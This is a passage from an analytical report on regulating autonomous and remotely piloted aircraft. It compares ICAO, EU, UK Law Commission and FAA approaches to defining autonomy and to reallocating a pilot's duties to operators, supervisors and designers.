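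The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observes in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) that pilots manage failures and conditions that designers did not anticipate. If a pilot has no way to perform a task, the automation must respond appropriately in "all possible operational conditions", because nobody can step in. Few designers could demonstrate that their automation would do so for a whole flight.

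In the paper that Newbery forwarded, IFALPA similarly wrote that pilots had prevented many serious incidents from becoming catastrophes, because people can make decisions in ambiguous situations, take over from failed systems and learn as they go. It gave no figures and was describing pilots on board. It added that a person on the ground would struggle to understand the situation well enough to use these abilities. Its argument therefore favours a pilot in the cockpit more than one at a remote station.

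The argument about software also does not apply to every autonomous aircraft. Regulators can use existing methods to analyse an aircraft that follows a fixed program, even if no pilot can intervene. Removing the pilot and using unpredictable software are separate design choices, although people often use "autonomous" for both.

### Experience before standards

Supporters of the exclusion can also point to how ICAO usually develops Standards. According to ICAO, participants at the 2007 meeting in Florida agreed that new Standards for uncrewed aircraft were not yet needed. States and other organizations would first write their own rules. As those rules matured, ICAO could include them in guidance, which would later help States agree on Standards.

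ICAO planned to bring remotely piloted aircraft into shared airspace by similar steps. In the concept of operations, it distinguished "accommodation" from "integration". Accommodation means making special arrangements for a small number of flights, such as a dedicated corridor or extra space around the aircraft. Integration means the aircraft can enter the airspace routinely. ICAO expected accommodation to last until 2025 and did not expect a complete set of rules and technology before 2031.

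Autonomous aircraft could follow the same path, with States authorizing domestic flights and sharing what they learn. Writing international Standards too early could commit ICAO to requirements that suit the first designs but not later ones.

ICAO recognized that its approach would fail unless States allowed some flights, because engineers and regulators would otherwise have nothing to learn from. For remotely piloted aircraft, it had a panel that could turn the lessons into Standards. According to Diotalevi's list, the panel's three new working groups cover the command link, detecting and avoiding traffic, and operations, but not autonomous aircraft. Waiting for experience requires someone to decide when there is enough of it, and so far nobody has that responsibility for autonomous aircraft.

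### The 2017 proposal on automation and autonomy

Anyone who wants to require a remote pilot must be able to tell a remotely piloted aircraft from an autonomous one. In 2017 "Human In The System", the human factors working group of ICAO's panel, argued that the manual's definitions blurred this difference. Shively drafted the group's proposal in *Autonomy and Automation* (2017) for the panel's meeting in Montréal that June.

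The group was concerned about flights that lose their command link. The manual calls any period of remotely piloted flight without pilot intervention an "autonomous operation", which includes flight without a working link. It also excludes autonomous aircraft "and their operations" from its scope. The group concluded that ICAO had accidentally excluded lost-link flight, even though the manual discusses it in its chapters on airworthiness, licensing, operations, detecting and avoiding hazards, the command link, and air traffic management.

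Shively proposed two changes. The first was to describe automation by system and task, because calling a whole aircraft automated or autonomous is imprecise. For example, an aircraft may navigate its route automatically, but the pilot may handle the radio and control take-off and landing by hand.

The second change was to define automation by how predictable the software is. A deterministic system follows preset rules and always produces the same output from the same inputs. A nondeterministic system behaves in ways that nobody can reliably predict, and over time it may produce different outputs from the same inputs. The group combined this distinction with the pilot's ability to intervene, which gave six cases:

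| Type of system | Pilot is informed and can intervene | Pilot cannot intervene because of lost link | Pilot cannot intervene by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1. Automation | 2. Automation | 3. Automation |
| Nondeterministic | 4. Human/autonomy teaming | 5. Autonomy | 6. Autonomy |

Under this typology, a deterministic system that loses its link is still automated, not autonomous. The group's example of case 3 was a system that meters fuel to an engine, and the group did not expect designers to exclude the pilot from complex tasks such as navigation. Its example of case 4 was a system that analyses information and offers the pilot options, which is close to the role pilots' associations now accept for AI. Cases 5 and 6 were hypothetical.

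The group recommended that the panel exclude autonomy and autonomous operations from its scope. The group did not expect any part of a remotely piloted aircraft system in civil airspace to be autonomous in the short term, given the technology of the time and "social, ethical and legal concerns". It also offered to define levels of automation for these systems, as the car industry had done for driving.

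No published record of the panel's decision on the proposal has been found, and the draft left its number and agenda item blank. The later rules in Annex 6 Part IV are consistent with the proposal's two main aims, because they exclude fully autonomous aircraft and include requirements for lost link. But the panel could have done both without the proposal, since the manual already excluded autonomous aircraft and discussed lost link at length. The panel dissolved the human factors group when it reorganized in March 2026.

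### Where the proposal goes wrong

The group misread ICAO's exclusion of autonomous aircraft "and their operations". The word "their" refers to autonomous aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link does not become an autonomous aircraft, because its design still allows a pilot to intervene.

The manual excludes other "types of aircraft" that nobody can manage in real time. This exclusion applies to a kind of aircraft, so it does not cover a temporary failure such as lost link either.

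The group would have had a better case against ICAO's concept of operations, published three months earlier. That document excluded "fully autonomous aircraft and operations", without the word "their", so a reader could take "operations" to include an autonomous period in a remotely piloted flight. That reading would still be odd, because the same document defines lost link and describes how an aircraft might have to avoid traffic automatically while the link is down.

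The group was right that the manual's definition of "autonomous operation" is unhelpful. Read literally, it covers any operation in which the pilot does not intervene, even if the pilot could. That includes an uneventful hour of cruise with a remote pilot watching the screens.

The proposed typology creates a new problem when a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link. An aircraft that uses a nondeterministic system to choose its route falls under case 4 (teaming) while the link works. If the link fails, it moves to case 5 (autonomy), which the group wanted to exclude from the panel's work. The proposal would therefore keep lost-link flight in scope for deterministic systems but exclude it for the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

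Case 3 raises the opposite problem. An aircraft that flies a fixed route by preset rules and accepts no commands would count as automated, so a rule against autonomy would not exclude it. The group did not have to deal with this because it assumed every remotely piloted aircraft has a working link in normal flight.

The typology's two tests for a deterministic system, repeatability and predictability, can also give different answers. A neural network that stops learning before it enters service can produce the same output every time it receives the same input, but its designers may be unable to predict what it will do with an input they have not tried. Such a network passes the first test and fails the second, and the typology does not specify which test determines whether it counts as deterministic.

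Regulators have since adopted part of the group's approach. Like the group, the FAA holds that designers automate tasks, not whole aircraft, and it considers the term "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements. But it calls a task autonomous when automation performs it without supervision and the pilot has no way to perform it, even if the software is predictable. It also advises against words such as "teaming", which can make people think of the software as a colleague and misjudge what it can do.

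### Five aircraft under three definitions

The European Union's rules on drone operations use a third definition, under which an operation is autonomous if an uncrewed aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". It depends on what the pilot can do during the flight, while ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft depends on what the design allows.

Taken literally, the EU definition of an autonomous operation would include a flight that has lost its link to the remote pilot. EASA's draft guidance, *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, excludes periods in which the remote pilot cannot intervene because of a lost link or an emergency procedure. The United Kingdom kept the same definition, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* states that a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return after the link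 fails, is not an autonomous operation.

The table applies ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft, the 2017 typology and the EU definition to five aircraft. Neither the typology nor the EU definition covers crewed aircraft, so the table applies them to the airliner by analogy.

| Aircraft | ICAO's definition | 2017 typology | EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on autopilot | Not autonomous | Automation (case 1) | Not autonomous |
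| Remotely piloted aircraft with lost link | Not autonomous | Automation (case 2) or autonomy (case 5) | Autonomous on the wording; not autonomous under the guidance |
| Twenty delivery drones with one person watching | Not autonomous if the person can manage each flight | Automation (case 1) or teaming (case 4), if the person can intervene in time | Not autonomous if the person can intervene |
| Air taxi whose supervisor can only order a diversion | Unclear | Different answers for different systems | Probably not autonomous |
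| Aircraft that accepts no commands | Autonomous | Automation (case 3) or autonomy (case 6) | Autonomous |

Airliners are the easy case because they have pilots on board who can take over from a conventional autopilot. IFALPA wants to preserve this arrangement as automation advances. In *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025), it asks that crews be able to instantly override or disconnect systems that affect the aircraft's flight path and energy.

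Under the typology, whether an aircraft that has lost its link counts as autonomous depends on its software. Under the guidance on the EU definition, it depends on why the pilot cannot intervene. EASA's draft excludes every loss of the link, whatever the aircraft does next. The CAA's explanation mentions only pre-programmed procedures, so it leaves open the status of an aircraft that works out its own response.

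The supervisor of the twenty drones may be allowed to intervene in a flight but not have time to do so. Suppose a gust causes five drones to need help at once, and each takes the supervisor two minutes. The fifth waits eight minutes, and its flight may be over by then. It is still not autonomous under ICAO's definition, because its design allows intervention and its link works. The 2017 typology requires the pilot to be informed as well as able to intervene, but it does not cover a pilot who is busy with another aircraft. The EU definition does not mention workload either.

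ICAO's manual would exclude the drones anyway, because one station manages several aircraft. IFALPA would also object, since it wants a remote pilot to operate only one aircraft at a time. The FAA is more open to managing several aircraft at once and expects some companies to have a group of people managing a larger group of aircraft. The drones may fit the FAA's category of "alternative" automation, which can perform a task without supervision while leaving the pilot able to perform it.

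The air taxi is the hardest to classify. Its supervisor can order a diversion, which seems to count as intervening in the management of the flight. But ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft refers to intervention by a pilot, and ICAO treats the authority to divert a flight as part of "operational control", which belongs to the operator. If the supervisor acts for the operator and is not a pilot, the taxi could be autonomous even though the supervisor can change where it lands.

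The taxi has no single classification under the 2017 typology because its navigation system accepts a human decision about the destination, but its flight controls and collision avoidance accept no human decisions. The EU definition requires only that the remote pilot be able to intervene, without specifying how much, so the power to divert the taxi is probably enough if the supervisor counts as a remote pilot. A company could therefore keep an aircraft in the permitted category by adding a single command, even one that could not prevent most accidents.

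An aircraft that accepts no commands is autonomous under both ICAO's and the EU's definitions, but under the 2017 typology it is autonomous only if its software is nondeterministic. Under that typology, a cargo aircraft that accepted no commands and flew a fixed route by fixed rules would be automated, not autonomous. Regulators could predict what it would do, so unpredictable software would not be a reason to exclude it. They would still have a reason to exclude it, because air traffic controllers would have no pilot to ask for a change of course.

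## The case for moving the pilot's responsibilities to operators, supervisors and designers

Aviation law gave the duties of command to one pilot because someone in the cockpit was best placed to carry them out. Supporters of reallocation argue that this reason disappears when a machine does the flying, so the law can divide the duties. The company that chooses the aircraft, maintains it and profits from its flights may be better suited to hold most of them than an employee with almost nothing to do but watch a screen.

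The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind. The Commission, an independent body that proposes law reforms for England and Wales, published it on 20 May 2026 after a three-year review. The paper's 38 recommendations do not themselves change the law. The UK Government was due to give an interim response within six months and is due to give a full one within a year.

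### Why a company might be the better holder

Suppose a delivery company operates twenty drones whose software misjudges gusts near tall buildings. An employee who notices the problem might save one drone by ordering it to land. The company can ground all twenty, and the designer can correct the software in every drone it has sold. If the regulator suspended the employee after a crash, the software would still have the fault.

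The company also decides how many drones each employee watches. If the employee is legally responsible for missing a warning, the company can save on wages by giving each employee more drones to watch, while the employee carries much of the legal risk. If the company could lose its own permission to fly, it has a reason to hire more staff.

The Law Commission made a related economic argument in its impact assessment. Operators may spend too little on safety when passengers, other airspace users and people on the ground bear part of the risk. Insurers struggle to price that risk when the law does not specify who is responsible for which duty, so cover becomes expensive or unavailable. Clear duties should help with both problems, although the Commission did not quantify the benefit.

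The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) already works on a similar principle. According to the Law Commission's consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024), the CAA places "primary responsibility on those performing an activity" and expects them to show how they manage their own risk. In an autonomous flight, the party performing the activity would most obviously be the operator.

None of this fully answers the pilots' associations, which want someone in command who can resist the company. An operator cannot independently check itself, so the regulator would have to do it, and the regulator mostly acts before or after a flight. Its heaviest sanction, withdrawing the operator's certificate, may also be too severe to use. The Law Commission observed that withdrawing a certificate from an air traffic service provider is a last resort, so minor breaches need smaller, graduated penalties. A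 regulator would face the same difficulty with a drone company that delivers a hospital's blood samples.

### Where the Law Commission draws the line

The Law Commission recommended keeping the UK's present test for an autonomous operation, which is whether the remote pilot can intervene. Most who responded on this point supported the recommendation. Anyone who oversees an automatic flight and can change its course at any time is therefore a remote pilot, even if they never do so. The Commission acknowledged that the test makes it hard for a flight to count as autonomous and easy for it to count as remotely piloted.

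The remote pilot would take on the duties of a pilot in command, whom UK law calls the "commander" on commercial flights. References to a pilot in the existing air navigation rules would include a remote pilot, so that nobody could escape a duty because of the wording. On a passenger flight, the remote pilot would be legally responsible for the checks before departure, even if ground staff or sensors carried out most of them.

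For remotely piloted flight, the Commission's scheme is close to what pilots' associations want, with one licensed person responsible for the flight. The pilot's duties shift towards the operator only when nobody can intervene.

Some consultees wanted a new legal role of "flight supervisor", for a person who oversees several aircraft and overrides the automation when necessary. The Commission decided against it because such a person would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot, a role that already covered the work and fitted the Chicago Convention. The Commission also thought it was too early to define a new role that would suit every kind of aircraft.

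An air taxi supervisor who can only order a diversion would probably count as a remote pilot. The supervisor would then have all the commander's duties, including the duty to avoid collisions that a diversion order could not prevent.

This gives a company another reason to add a single command just to keep a flight out of the autonomous category, because the pilot's duties would then stay with one employee. The company would still have its own duties, such as maintaining the aircraft and running a safety management system. The definition alone would not prevent this arrangement, but the CAA could refuse to authorize it.

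### Several aircraft and changes of mode

No specific UK law prohibits one person from piloting several drones at once, except in the low-risk open category, but no law confirms that it is allowed. The Commission recommended that, if the CAA authorizes such flights, the regulations should state that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft simultaneously.

Most consultees wanted an upper limit on the number of aircraft, but most of those who did would not have the law set a fixed figure. The Commission concluded that a fixed limit "would risk being arbitrary", as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. It left the CAA to set the number in each operator's authorization, for which the CAA would need evidence of how many aircraft one person can watch. The Commission also asked the Government to consider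 these flights in its review of insurance requirements.

An aircraft might also change modes during a flight, for example by flying under a remote pilot near an airport and autonomously over the sea. UK drone regulations do not address this. The Law Commission found very little discussion of it among companies or regulators, and too little information to recommend a general change in the law. If the Government permits switching, the Commission wants rules on the conditions for a transfer and on who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

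The hardest question is who is responsible when the software transfers control to a remote pilot. Suppose a pilot accepts control and another aircraft crosses the path twenty seconds later. If responsibility passes at the moment of acceptance, the pilot is responsible for a situation that the software created. If the operator keeps responsibility for the first two minutes, the pilot can steer the aircraft without being responsible for where it goes. The rules could allow transfers only in calm conditions with no other traffic nearby, but designers may most want the software to hand over to a pilot when something has gone wrong.

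Because the CAA makes an exception for pre-programmed emergency procedures, a lost link would not necessarily count as a change of mode, so the pilot's duties would not automatically pass to the operator each time the link failed.

### What passes to the operator

UK law already has a rule for autonomous flights in the specific category. The operator must allocate a list of responsibilities that would otherwise belong to the remote pilot, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission pointed out that an operator would find it difficult to allocate these to anyone when nobody can steer. It recommended instead that the operator have a duty to use an aircraft that can:

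- comply with the limits and conditions of the authorization
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and discontinue the flight if continuing may endanger others, property or the environment
- comply with restrictions in designated zones
- comply with the operator's procedures
- stay away from emergency response efforts, unless the emergency services give permission

This would turn a duty about conduct into one about equipment. An operator would meet it largely by choosing the right aircraft, and a regulator could test the aircraft before it flew. Enforcement after an accident would be harder, because no equipment can avoid "any risk" of collision. The regulator would have to decide what level of performance is good enough, or every collision with a crewed aircraft would seem to prove that the operator had broken the law.

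The second item on the list also requires a judgment, because landing early can endanger people too, and the software has to compare that danger with the danger of flying on. The operator would be responsible for buying an aircraft that makes this comparison acceptably, but the recommendation does not define "acceptably".

The Commission was more tentative about the certified category, which includes air taxis. UK law has no operating requirements for autonomous flights in this category. The Commission considered giving the pilot's duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor. Unlike the supervisor that consultees had proposed, this one could not intervene in the flight, but might be responsible for pre-departure checks, safety briefings, seat belts and accident reports.

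The Commission broadly preferred giving the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, because one body would then be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. The operator could delegate practical tasks to staff, including a flight supervisor, or use technology to meet some duties. For example, the aircraft could notify the company that the luggage is secure. But the Commission considered the future of these flights too uncertain for a formal recommendation.

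The Law Commission also left open whether a self-flying aircraft should be able to depart from the rules of the air for safety reasons, as a pilot can. Its 2024 consultation had raised the question, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Law Commission targets flying taxis in latest legal reform proposal*, but none of the 38 recommendations resolves it. The Commission instead proposed a forum in which regulators, companies and other airspace users would work on the rules.

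Unforeseeable emergencies create a similar gap. For remotely piloted passenger aircraft, the Commission would require operators to have procedures for "any reasonably foreseeable emergency situation", and it decided against extending this to unforeseeable ones. This limit is sensible when a remote pilot can improvise. If the same standard applied to an autonomous air taxi, the operator could comply fully and still have no plan for an emergency that causes a crash.

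The Commission was firmer on flight data recorders, recommending that they be mandatory for autonomous drones and autonomous passenger aircraft. It did not specify what they should record. Position, height and speed would show what the aircraft did, but to work out why, investigators would also need the software version, the sensor readings and the options the software rejected.

### Passengers with no crew on board

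An air taxi may carry passengers without cabin crew. For remotely piloted flights, the Commission recommended giving the remote pilot a commander's powers over people on board, including the power to authorize passengers to restrain one another. The operator would have to ensure that passengers could always contact a crew member.

If one passenger began forcing the door, for example, another could call the remote pilot and get permission to restrain them. If the call failed and the case was urgent, the second passenger could act without permission, as passengers on crewed flights already can. Any cabin crew who could not reach the pilot would have wider powers than they have now.

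The remote pilot would also have to keep dangerously drunk passengers off the aircraft and make sure that everyone received a safety briefing and wore a seat belt when required. Staff on the ground could help, but the pilot would remain legally responsible.

All of this assumes a remote pilot. For an autonomous air taxi, a law could give the power to authorize restraint to a flight supervisor on the ground. That person would need a camera and a working voice connection but would not need control over the flight. This is one of the better uses for such a role, because the supervisor would be responsible only for a decision they could make.

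### Company responsibility in the proposed US rules

The United States may go further than the Law Commission in separating oversight of a flight from piloting it. Under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, in August 2025. These would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) fly routinely below 400 feet without waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

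According to AirData's *Part 108*, Part 107 is for individual remote pilots, while Part 108 is for organizations. Under the Part 108 proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of a company's drone operations, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The FAA would instead rely mainly on the company, which would need the agency's approval to operate. In the UK, a flight coordinator who could change a drone's course would be a remote pilot.

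The proposal would also move part of the duty to avoid collisions to other pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. A glider pilot without broadcasting equipment could therefore have to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see.

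The British Gliding Association raised a similar worry in its response to the second UK consultation, reproduced in the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2026). It asked that new laws place no additional obligations on crewed aviation, particularly in uncontrolled airspace. A scheme for reassigning the pilot's duties may look complete because it gives some of them to people who had no part in the flight.

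The FAA reopened public comments on these right-of-way provisions in January 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, and by law it must issue the rule by 7 December. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to Ryan. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the substance of the final rule was not public when the FAA submitted it. The roles and the right-of-way provisions may therefore differ from those in the proposal.

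### The European Union's rule on allocation

The duty to allocate a pilot's tasks when there is no pilot originated in the EU's regulation on drone operations, which the UK copied into its own law. An EU operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, properly allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks. Like the UK, the EU excludes autonomous operations from the open category, so the operator needs an authorization or certificate before flying.

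This approach is the most flexible because the regulation does not specify who must receive each task. One employee could check the weather, another could monitor airspace closures, and the software could avoid traffic. The authority can examine the arrangement before it authorizes the flight. But the Law Commission's criticism also applies here, because assigning an employee the task of avoiding collisions does not give that employee any means of doing so.

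The Commission's equipment duty would remove the temptation to name someone who has no control. But it would also lose some of the EU rule's usefulness, since an operator still needs people for tasks on the ground. The law could combine the two approaches by requiring operators to assign people the tasks they can perform and to use suitable equipment for the rest.

### EHang's passenger aircraft in China

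China has already certified a pilotless passenger aircraft and a company to operate it. The aircraft is EHang's EH216-S, a small electric model that takes off and lands vertically. EHang holds type, airworthiness and production certificates for it, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). In 2025 China's aviation regulator granted Hey Airlines in Hefei an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights. EHang had created the airline a year earlier as a joint venture with the city's agency for state-owned assets.

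The regulator can therefore act against the design or against the operator, with no pilot on board to hold responsible. The joint venture also closely connects the operator to the people who wrote the software. But the operator may be slower to ground an aircraft that one of its shareholders makes.

Whether the EH216-S is autonomous in ICAO's sense, and not merely pilotless, depends on what commands ground staff can send it during a flight.

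Accounts of its commercial status conflict. In July, Moran (2026) reported in *The flying taxi has been "five years away* that sightseeing tickets were already on sale in two Chinese cities. In September 闫 still described commercial operations as a future step, while 陈 (2026), in *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine*, described a commercial trial phase that would begin with sightseeing. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* refers to an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". The undisputed certificates do not seem to have been enough to start regular commercial service.

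An EHang executive said that the aircraft had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. This experience is useful, but it cannot show that the aircraft is as safe as an airliner. If 5,000 similar and independent flights have no fatal accidents, the usual 95% upper limit on the accident rate is 3 ÷ 5,000, or about one in 1,700 flights. The Law Commission reports that the UK's standard for commercial passenger aircraft of this type allows no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No operator could fly enough trials to demonstrate that rate, so a regulator has to rely on its analysis of the design.

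### What each holder can control

The table compares the operator, the supervisor and the designer as holders of the pilot's regulatory duties. The sanctions available vary between countries.

| Holder | What it can control | Sanctions that can reach it | How the allocation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Choice of aircraft, maintenance, routes, weather limits, staffing and whether to keep flying | Restriction or loss of its authorization or certificate; fines; prosecution | It may not understand the software, and nobody independent resists commercial pressure during the flight |
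| Supervisor | Checks on the ground, and any commands the aircraft accepts, if there is time to use them | Suspension of a licence, if the role requires one; dismissal; prosecution | The supervisor takes the blame for an accident they could not prevent, and the fault remains in the fleet |
| Designer | Software, sensors, operating limits and updates | Restriction or loss of the type certificate; compulsory design changes | It does not control daily operations and may be in another country |

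No single party controls everything a pilot controlled. The operator comes closest, because it can stop flying, replace the aircraft or change the supervisor's workload. That supports the Law Commission's preference for making the operator responsible overall, but only if the designer has duties of its own.

### A supervisor who could not have prevented the accident

Opponents of moving the pilot's responsibilities worry that companies will use supervisors to take the blame. The pilots' associations demand that accountability match control, and that demand applies directly to a supervisor with more aircraft than one person can help at once.

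One reply is to limit the supervisor's duties to what they can actually do. The Law Commission's second version of a flight supervisor, who cannot intervene in the flight, fits this principle well. Its treatment of remote pilots fits less well, because anyone who can intervene would take on all of a remote pilot's duties, however many aircraft they oversee. The CAA could reduce the unfairness by authorizing only workloads that leave time to respond. The law could go further and make the operator responsible whenever it assigns more aircraft than the authorization allows.

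Aviation's "just culture" also offers some protection. Under this principle, investigators try to find out what went wrong without assigning blame, so that people report mistakes openly. The CAA told the Law Commission that increasing automation would require careful thought about just culture, because people would still be involved but with different roles and responsibilities. A supervisor who expects to lose their job over every missed alert has a reason to keep quiet about the ones that caused no harm. The company would then learn that its screens were overloaded only after an accident.

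### A designer far from daily operations

A designer decides in advance much of what a pilot would have decided in the air, such as how much risk to an engine is acceptable to avoid a collision. This is a good reason to give the designer regulatory duties. But the designer does not know whether an operator cleaned the sensors that morning, loaded the cargo correctly or launched into freezing rain.

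Supporters can answer that aviation already divides responsibility this way. The designer sets operating limits and shows that the aircraft is safe within them, and the operator keeps the aircraft within those limits. For autonomous aircraft, the designer would also have to specify which unusual situations the software can handle, because no pilot would be there to deal with the others.

Accidents at the edge of the limits would still cause disputes. If a designer approves flight in "light rain" and a sensor fails in a shower, the designer and the operator can each blame the other. Precise limits and recorded data would help. It would also help to require operators to report unexpected behaviour and designers to act on the reports, since a designer with customers in many cities may see a pattern that no single operator could.

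A third party may also be involved, because drones are likely to rely on automated traffic services for information about other aircraft and obstacles. D-RisQ, a software company, told the Law Commission that an autonomous aircraft must be able to ensure its safety in real time using systems on board, without depending on a system on the ground. Otherwise, it argued, it would be difficult to decide what was at fault after an accident. Keeping the safety functions on board would make the designer's duty clearer, but the aircraft might still need outside information about airspace closures.

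### An operator that cannot inspect the software

A delivery company may have no engineers who can evaluate its drones' software, and the manufacturer may refuse to disclose the code. Making the company responsible for choosing a capable aircraft then seems to require a judgment it cannot make.

Airlines similarly do not normally inspect the code in an autopilot, and they rely on the regulator that certified the aircraft. An operator can also demand test results, buy from a manufacturer with a good record, begin with low-risk routes and stop flying when something unexpected happens. The operator needs only enough information to decide whether to keep using the aircraft.

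The comparison with airlines is imperfect because an airline's pilots can disconnect an autopilot that behaves strangely. The operator of an autonomous aircraft learns of a fault either after the flight or during it, when it cannot control the aircraft. Certification would therefore have to cover more. The Law Commission considered the existing certification framework sufficient for less advanced AI but thought that more advanced AI might require a review of it. It did not expect regulators to approve such advanced systems for at least a decade.

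Many drones in the specific category also have no type certificate, so the operator may have only a risk assessment and the manufacturer's assurances to rely on. If the operator must use an aircraft that can avoid collisions, someone with the necessary expertise should have to confirm that it can. The law could place that duty on the designer and let the operator rely on the confirmation unless the operator had reason to doubt it.

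Software updates complicate this further, because an update can change how a drone responds to other aircraft after the operator has assessed it. The operator would then be responsible for a drone that behaves differently from the one it chose. A workable rule would require the designer to disclose significant changes, the regulator to decide which ones need approval, and the operator to ground the drone until any required approval is given.

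A State can impose these duties fairly easily when the operator and the designer are both within its jurisdiction. If the designer is abroad, the State may have to rely on a foreign regulator to examine the software and enforce the duty to disclose changes. The Law Commission nevertheless advised the UK not to wait for ICAO Standards, because these take a long time to develop and national rules influence what ICAO adopts.

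## The case for international standards on autonomous flight

A State can decide who is responsible for an autonomous flight within its own territory, but it cannot make other States accept that decision or change the rules over the high seas. If every State follows the Law Commission's advice and legislates without waiting for ICAO, an operator could find that each State defines "autonomous" differently, assigns the pilot's duties to a different party and tests the software differently. Supporters of international standards want ICAO to settle some of these questions before States write different answers into law.

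### Why act before national rules diverge

National schemes already differ. The same employee could be a flight coordinator under the proposed US rules and a remote pilot in the UK. A company flying between the two countries could solve this by getting that employee a licence. A licence would not help if one State required a person who can intervene and the other had certified an aircraft that accepts no commands.

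Even if two States permit cargo flights without a pilot in command, they cannot agree to waive the requirement for an ocean crossing, because Annex 2 governs that part of the flight and only ICAO can change the Annex.

International standards would probably help small States most, because a regulator with few engineers would struggle to assess a foreign autonomous aircraft without a common minimum standard to compare it with. Small States also have less say if ICAO waits, because the first national rules will come from countries whose companies are ready to fly, and national rules influence what ICAO later adopts.

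Some requests to ICAO have concerned autonomy directly. A working paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly asked the organization to define "a safe and orderly approach to the autonomy concept in aviation". It also asked that the Legal Committee, ICAO's standing body of government lawyers, consider studying the legal implications.

### Why others would wait

At the 2025 Assembly, Kazakhstan proposed that ICAO study common liability rules for autonomous flight. One delegation answered that it was too soon to assume that harmonization was the right solution, according to ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission* (2025). It wanted the technology and national liability laws to mature first. The delegation therefore doubted whether autonomous flight would need a common rule, in addition to asking for more time. Most delegations that spoke supported studying the subject, but they could still oppose any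 Standards that might follow.

In *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, aviation lawyers Stovold and Wilson (2026) describe ICAO's usual approach as "operational experience first, legal reform later". They expect States to approve domestic autonomous flights first, so the conflicts that push governments towards a treaty may not appear until international routes open. EHang's flights in China fit this pattern. Stovold and Wilson were writing about liability, but the same reasoning applies to operating rules.

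ICAO also has limited money and staff. It has not finished its rules for remotely piloted aircraft, and many of the same specialists would probably have to write the rules for autonomous ones. A State could reasonably want ICAO to finish the first set before starting the second.

These are good reasons not to adopt detailed Standards now, but they are weaker as reasons to put off starting work. ICAO takes so long to produce Standards that a group starting in 2027 would have years of national experience to draw on before it had to settle the details.

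### The Legal Committee's work since 2018

ICAO's legal work covers "unmanned (pilotless) aircraft", a term wide enough to include the autonomous aircraft that its technical Standards leave out.

The work grew out of a 2016 survey of national laws on remotely piloted aircraft. At the Legal Committee's September 2018 session, the Secretariat reported that no international legal issue urgently needed a new treaty. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 2* from that session records that many States still wanted the Committee to look for issues. China, Italy, Israel and Turkey asked for a task force or working group. The United States proposed a way to allow more uncrewed flights over the high seas, and the United Arab Emirates wanted the study to cover air taxis. A significant number of delegations saw no need to amend the Chicago Convention or write a new treaty.

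The Committee created a working group to assess whether States should reinterpret the existing treaties, amend them or adopt a new one. Under ICAO's *Terms of Reference* (2018), the group was to prioritize solutions that "do not entail lengthy procedural processes". The Council approved the work in November 2018.

A lack of money then kept the working group from starting. According to ICAO's *General Work Programme of the Legal Committee*, it was still on hold at the 2019 Assembly, where States broadly supported a cheaper study group under the Secretariat. ICAO's *Consideration of Other Items on the General Work Programme* (2024) dates the study group's creation to February 2020. The pandemic delayed its first meeting until August 2021, almost three years after the Committee decided to act.

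The study group split into one subgroup on the Chicago Convention and another on liability and security. ICAO's *Work Programme of the Organization in the Legal Field* (2025) reports that the first subgroup has examined how an aircraft with nobody on board can carry its certificate of airworthiness, whether electronic documents satisfy Article 29, how registration marks apply, and which rules govern flights over the high seas. These discussions matter for every uncrewed aircraft, but they do not settle who takes over the duties of a pilot in command when nobody can intervene.

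Kazakhstan wanted a separate group for autonomous aviation, but in 2025 the Assembly's Legal Commission broadly supported sending the country's proposal to this study group.

The Legal Committee held its 40th session in Montréal from 26 to 30 October 2026. ICAO's *Review of the General Work Programme of the Legal Committee* (2026), prepared for the session, listed pilotless aircraft third among eight subjects. It also noted that ICAO's regular budget could not support all the activities proposed under the programme.

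ICAO's list of documents for the session includes three papers on uncrewed aircraft, none with autonomous flight in its title. The Secretariat and ALADA, the Latin American air law association, each presented one under the general title of the agenda item. The Dominican Republic presented the third, on harmonizing the legal framework for uncrewed aircraft and urban air mobility, which includes air taxis. At the previous session, in 2024, the country had offered to support work on a unified framework for liability and insurance.

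The Committee confirmed that ICAO should continue working on how the Chicago Convention and other existing treaties apply to aircraft with no pilot on board. This work is meant to avoid fragmented national rules and help new technologies enter service safely, according to the announcement in ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). The announcement contains no separate decision on autonomous aircraft, no proposed wording and no deadline. The Committee's proposals now go to the Council.

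ICAO has agreed that fragmentation is a problem, which supports the States that fear it, but it has not required the States that prefer to wait to accept any new rule.

### Air taxis, flight rules and artificial intelligence

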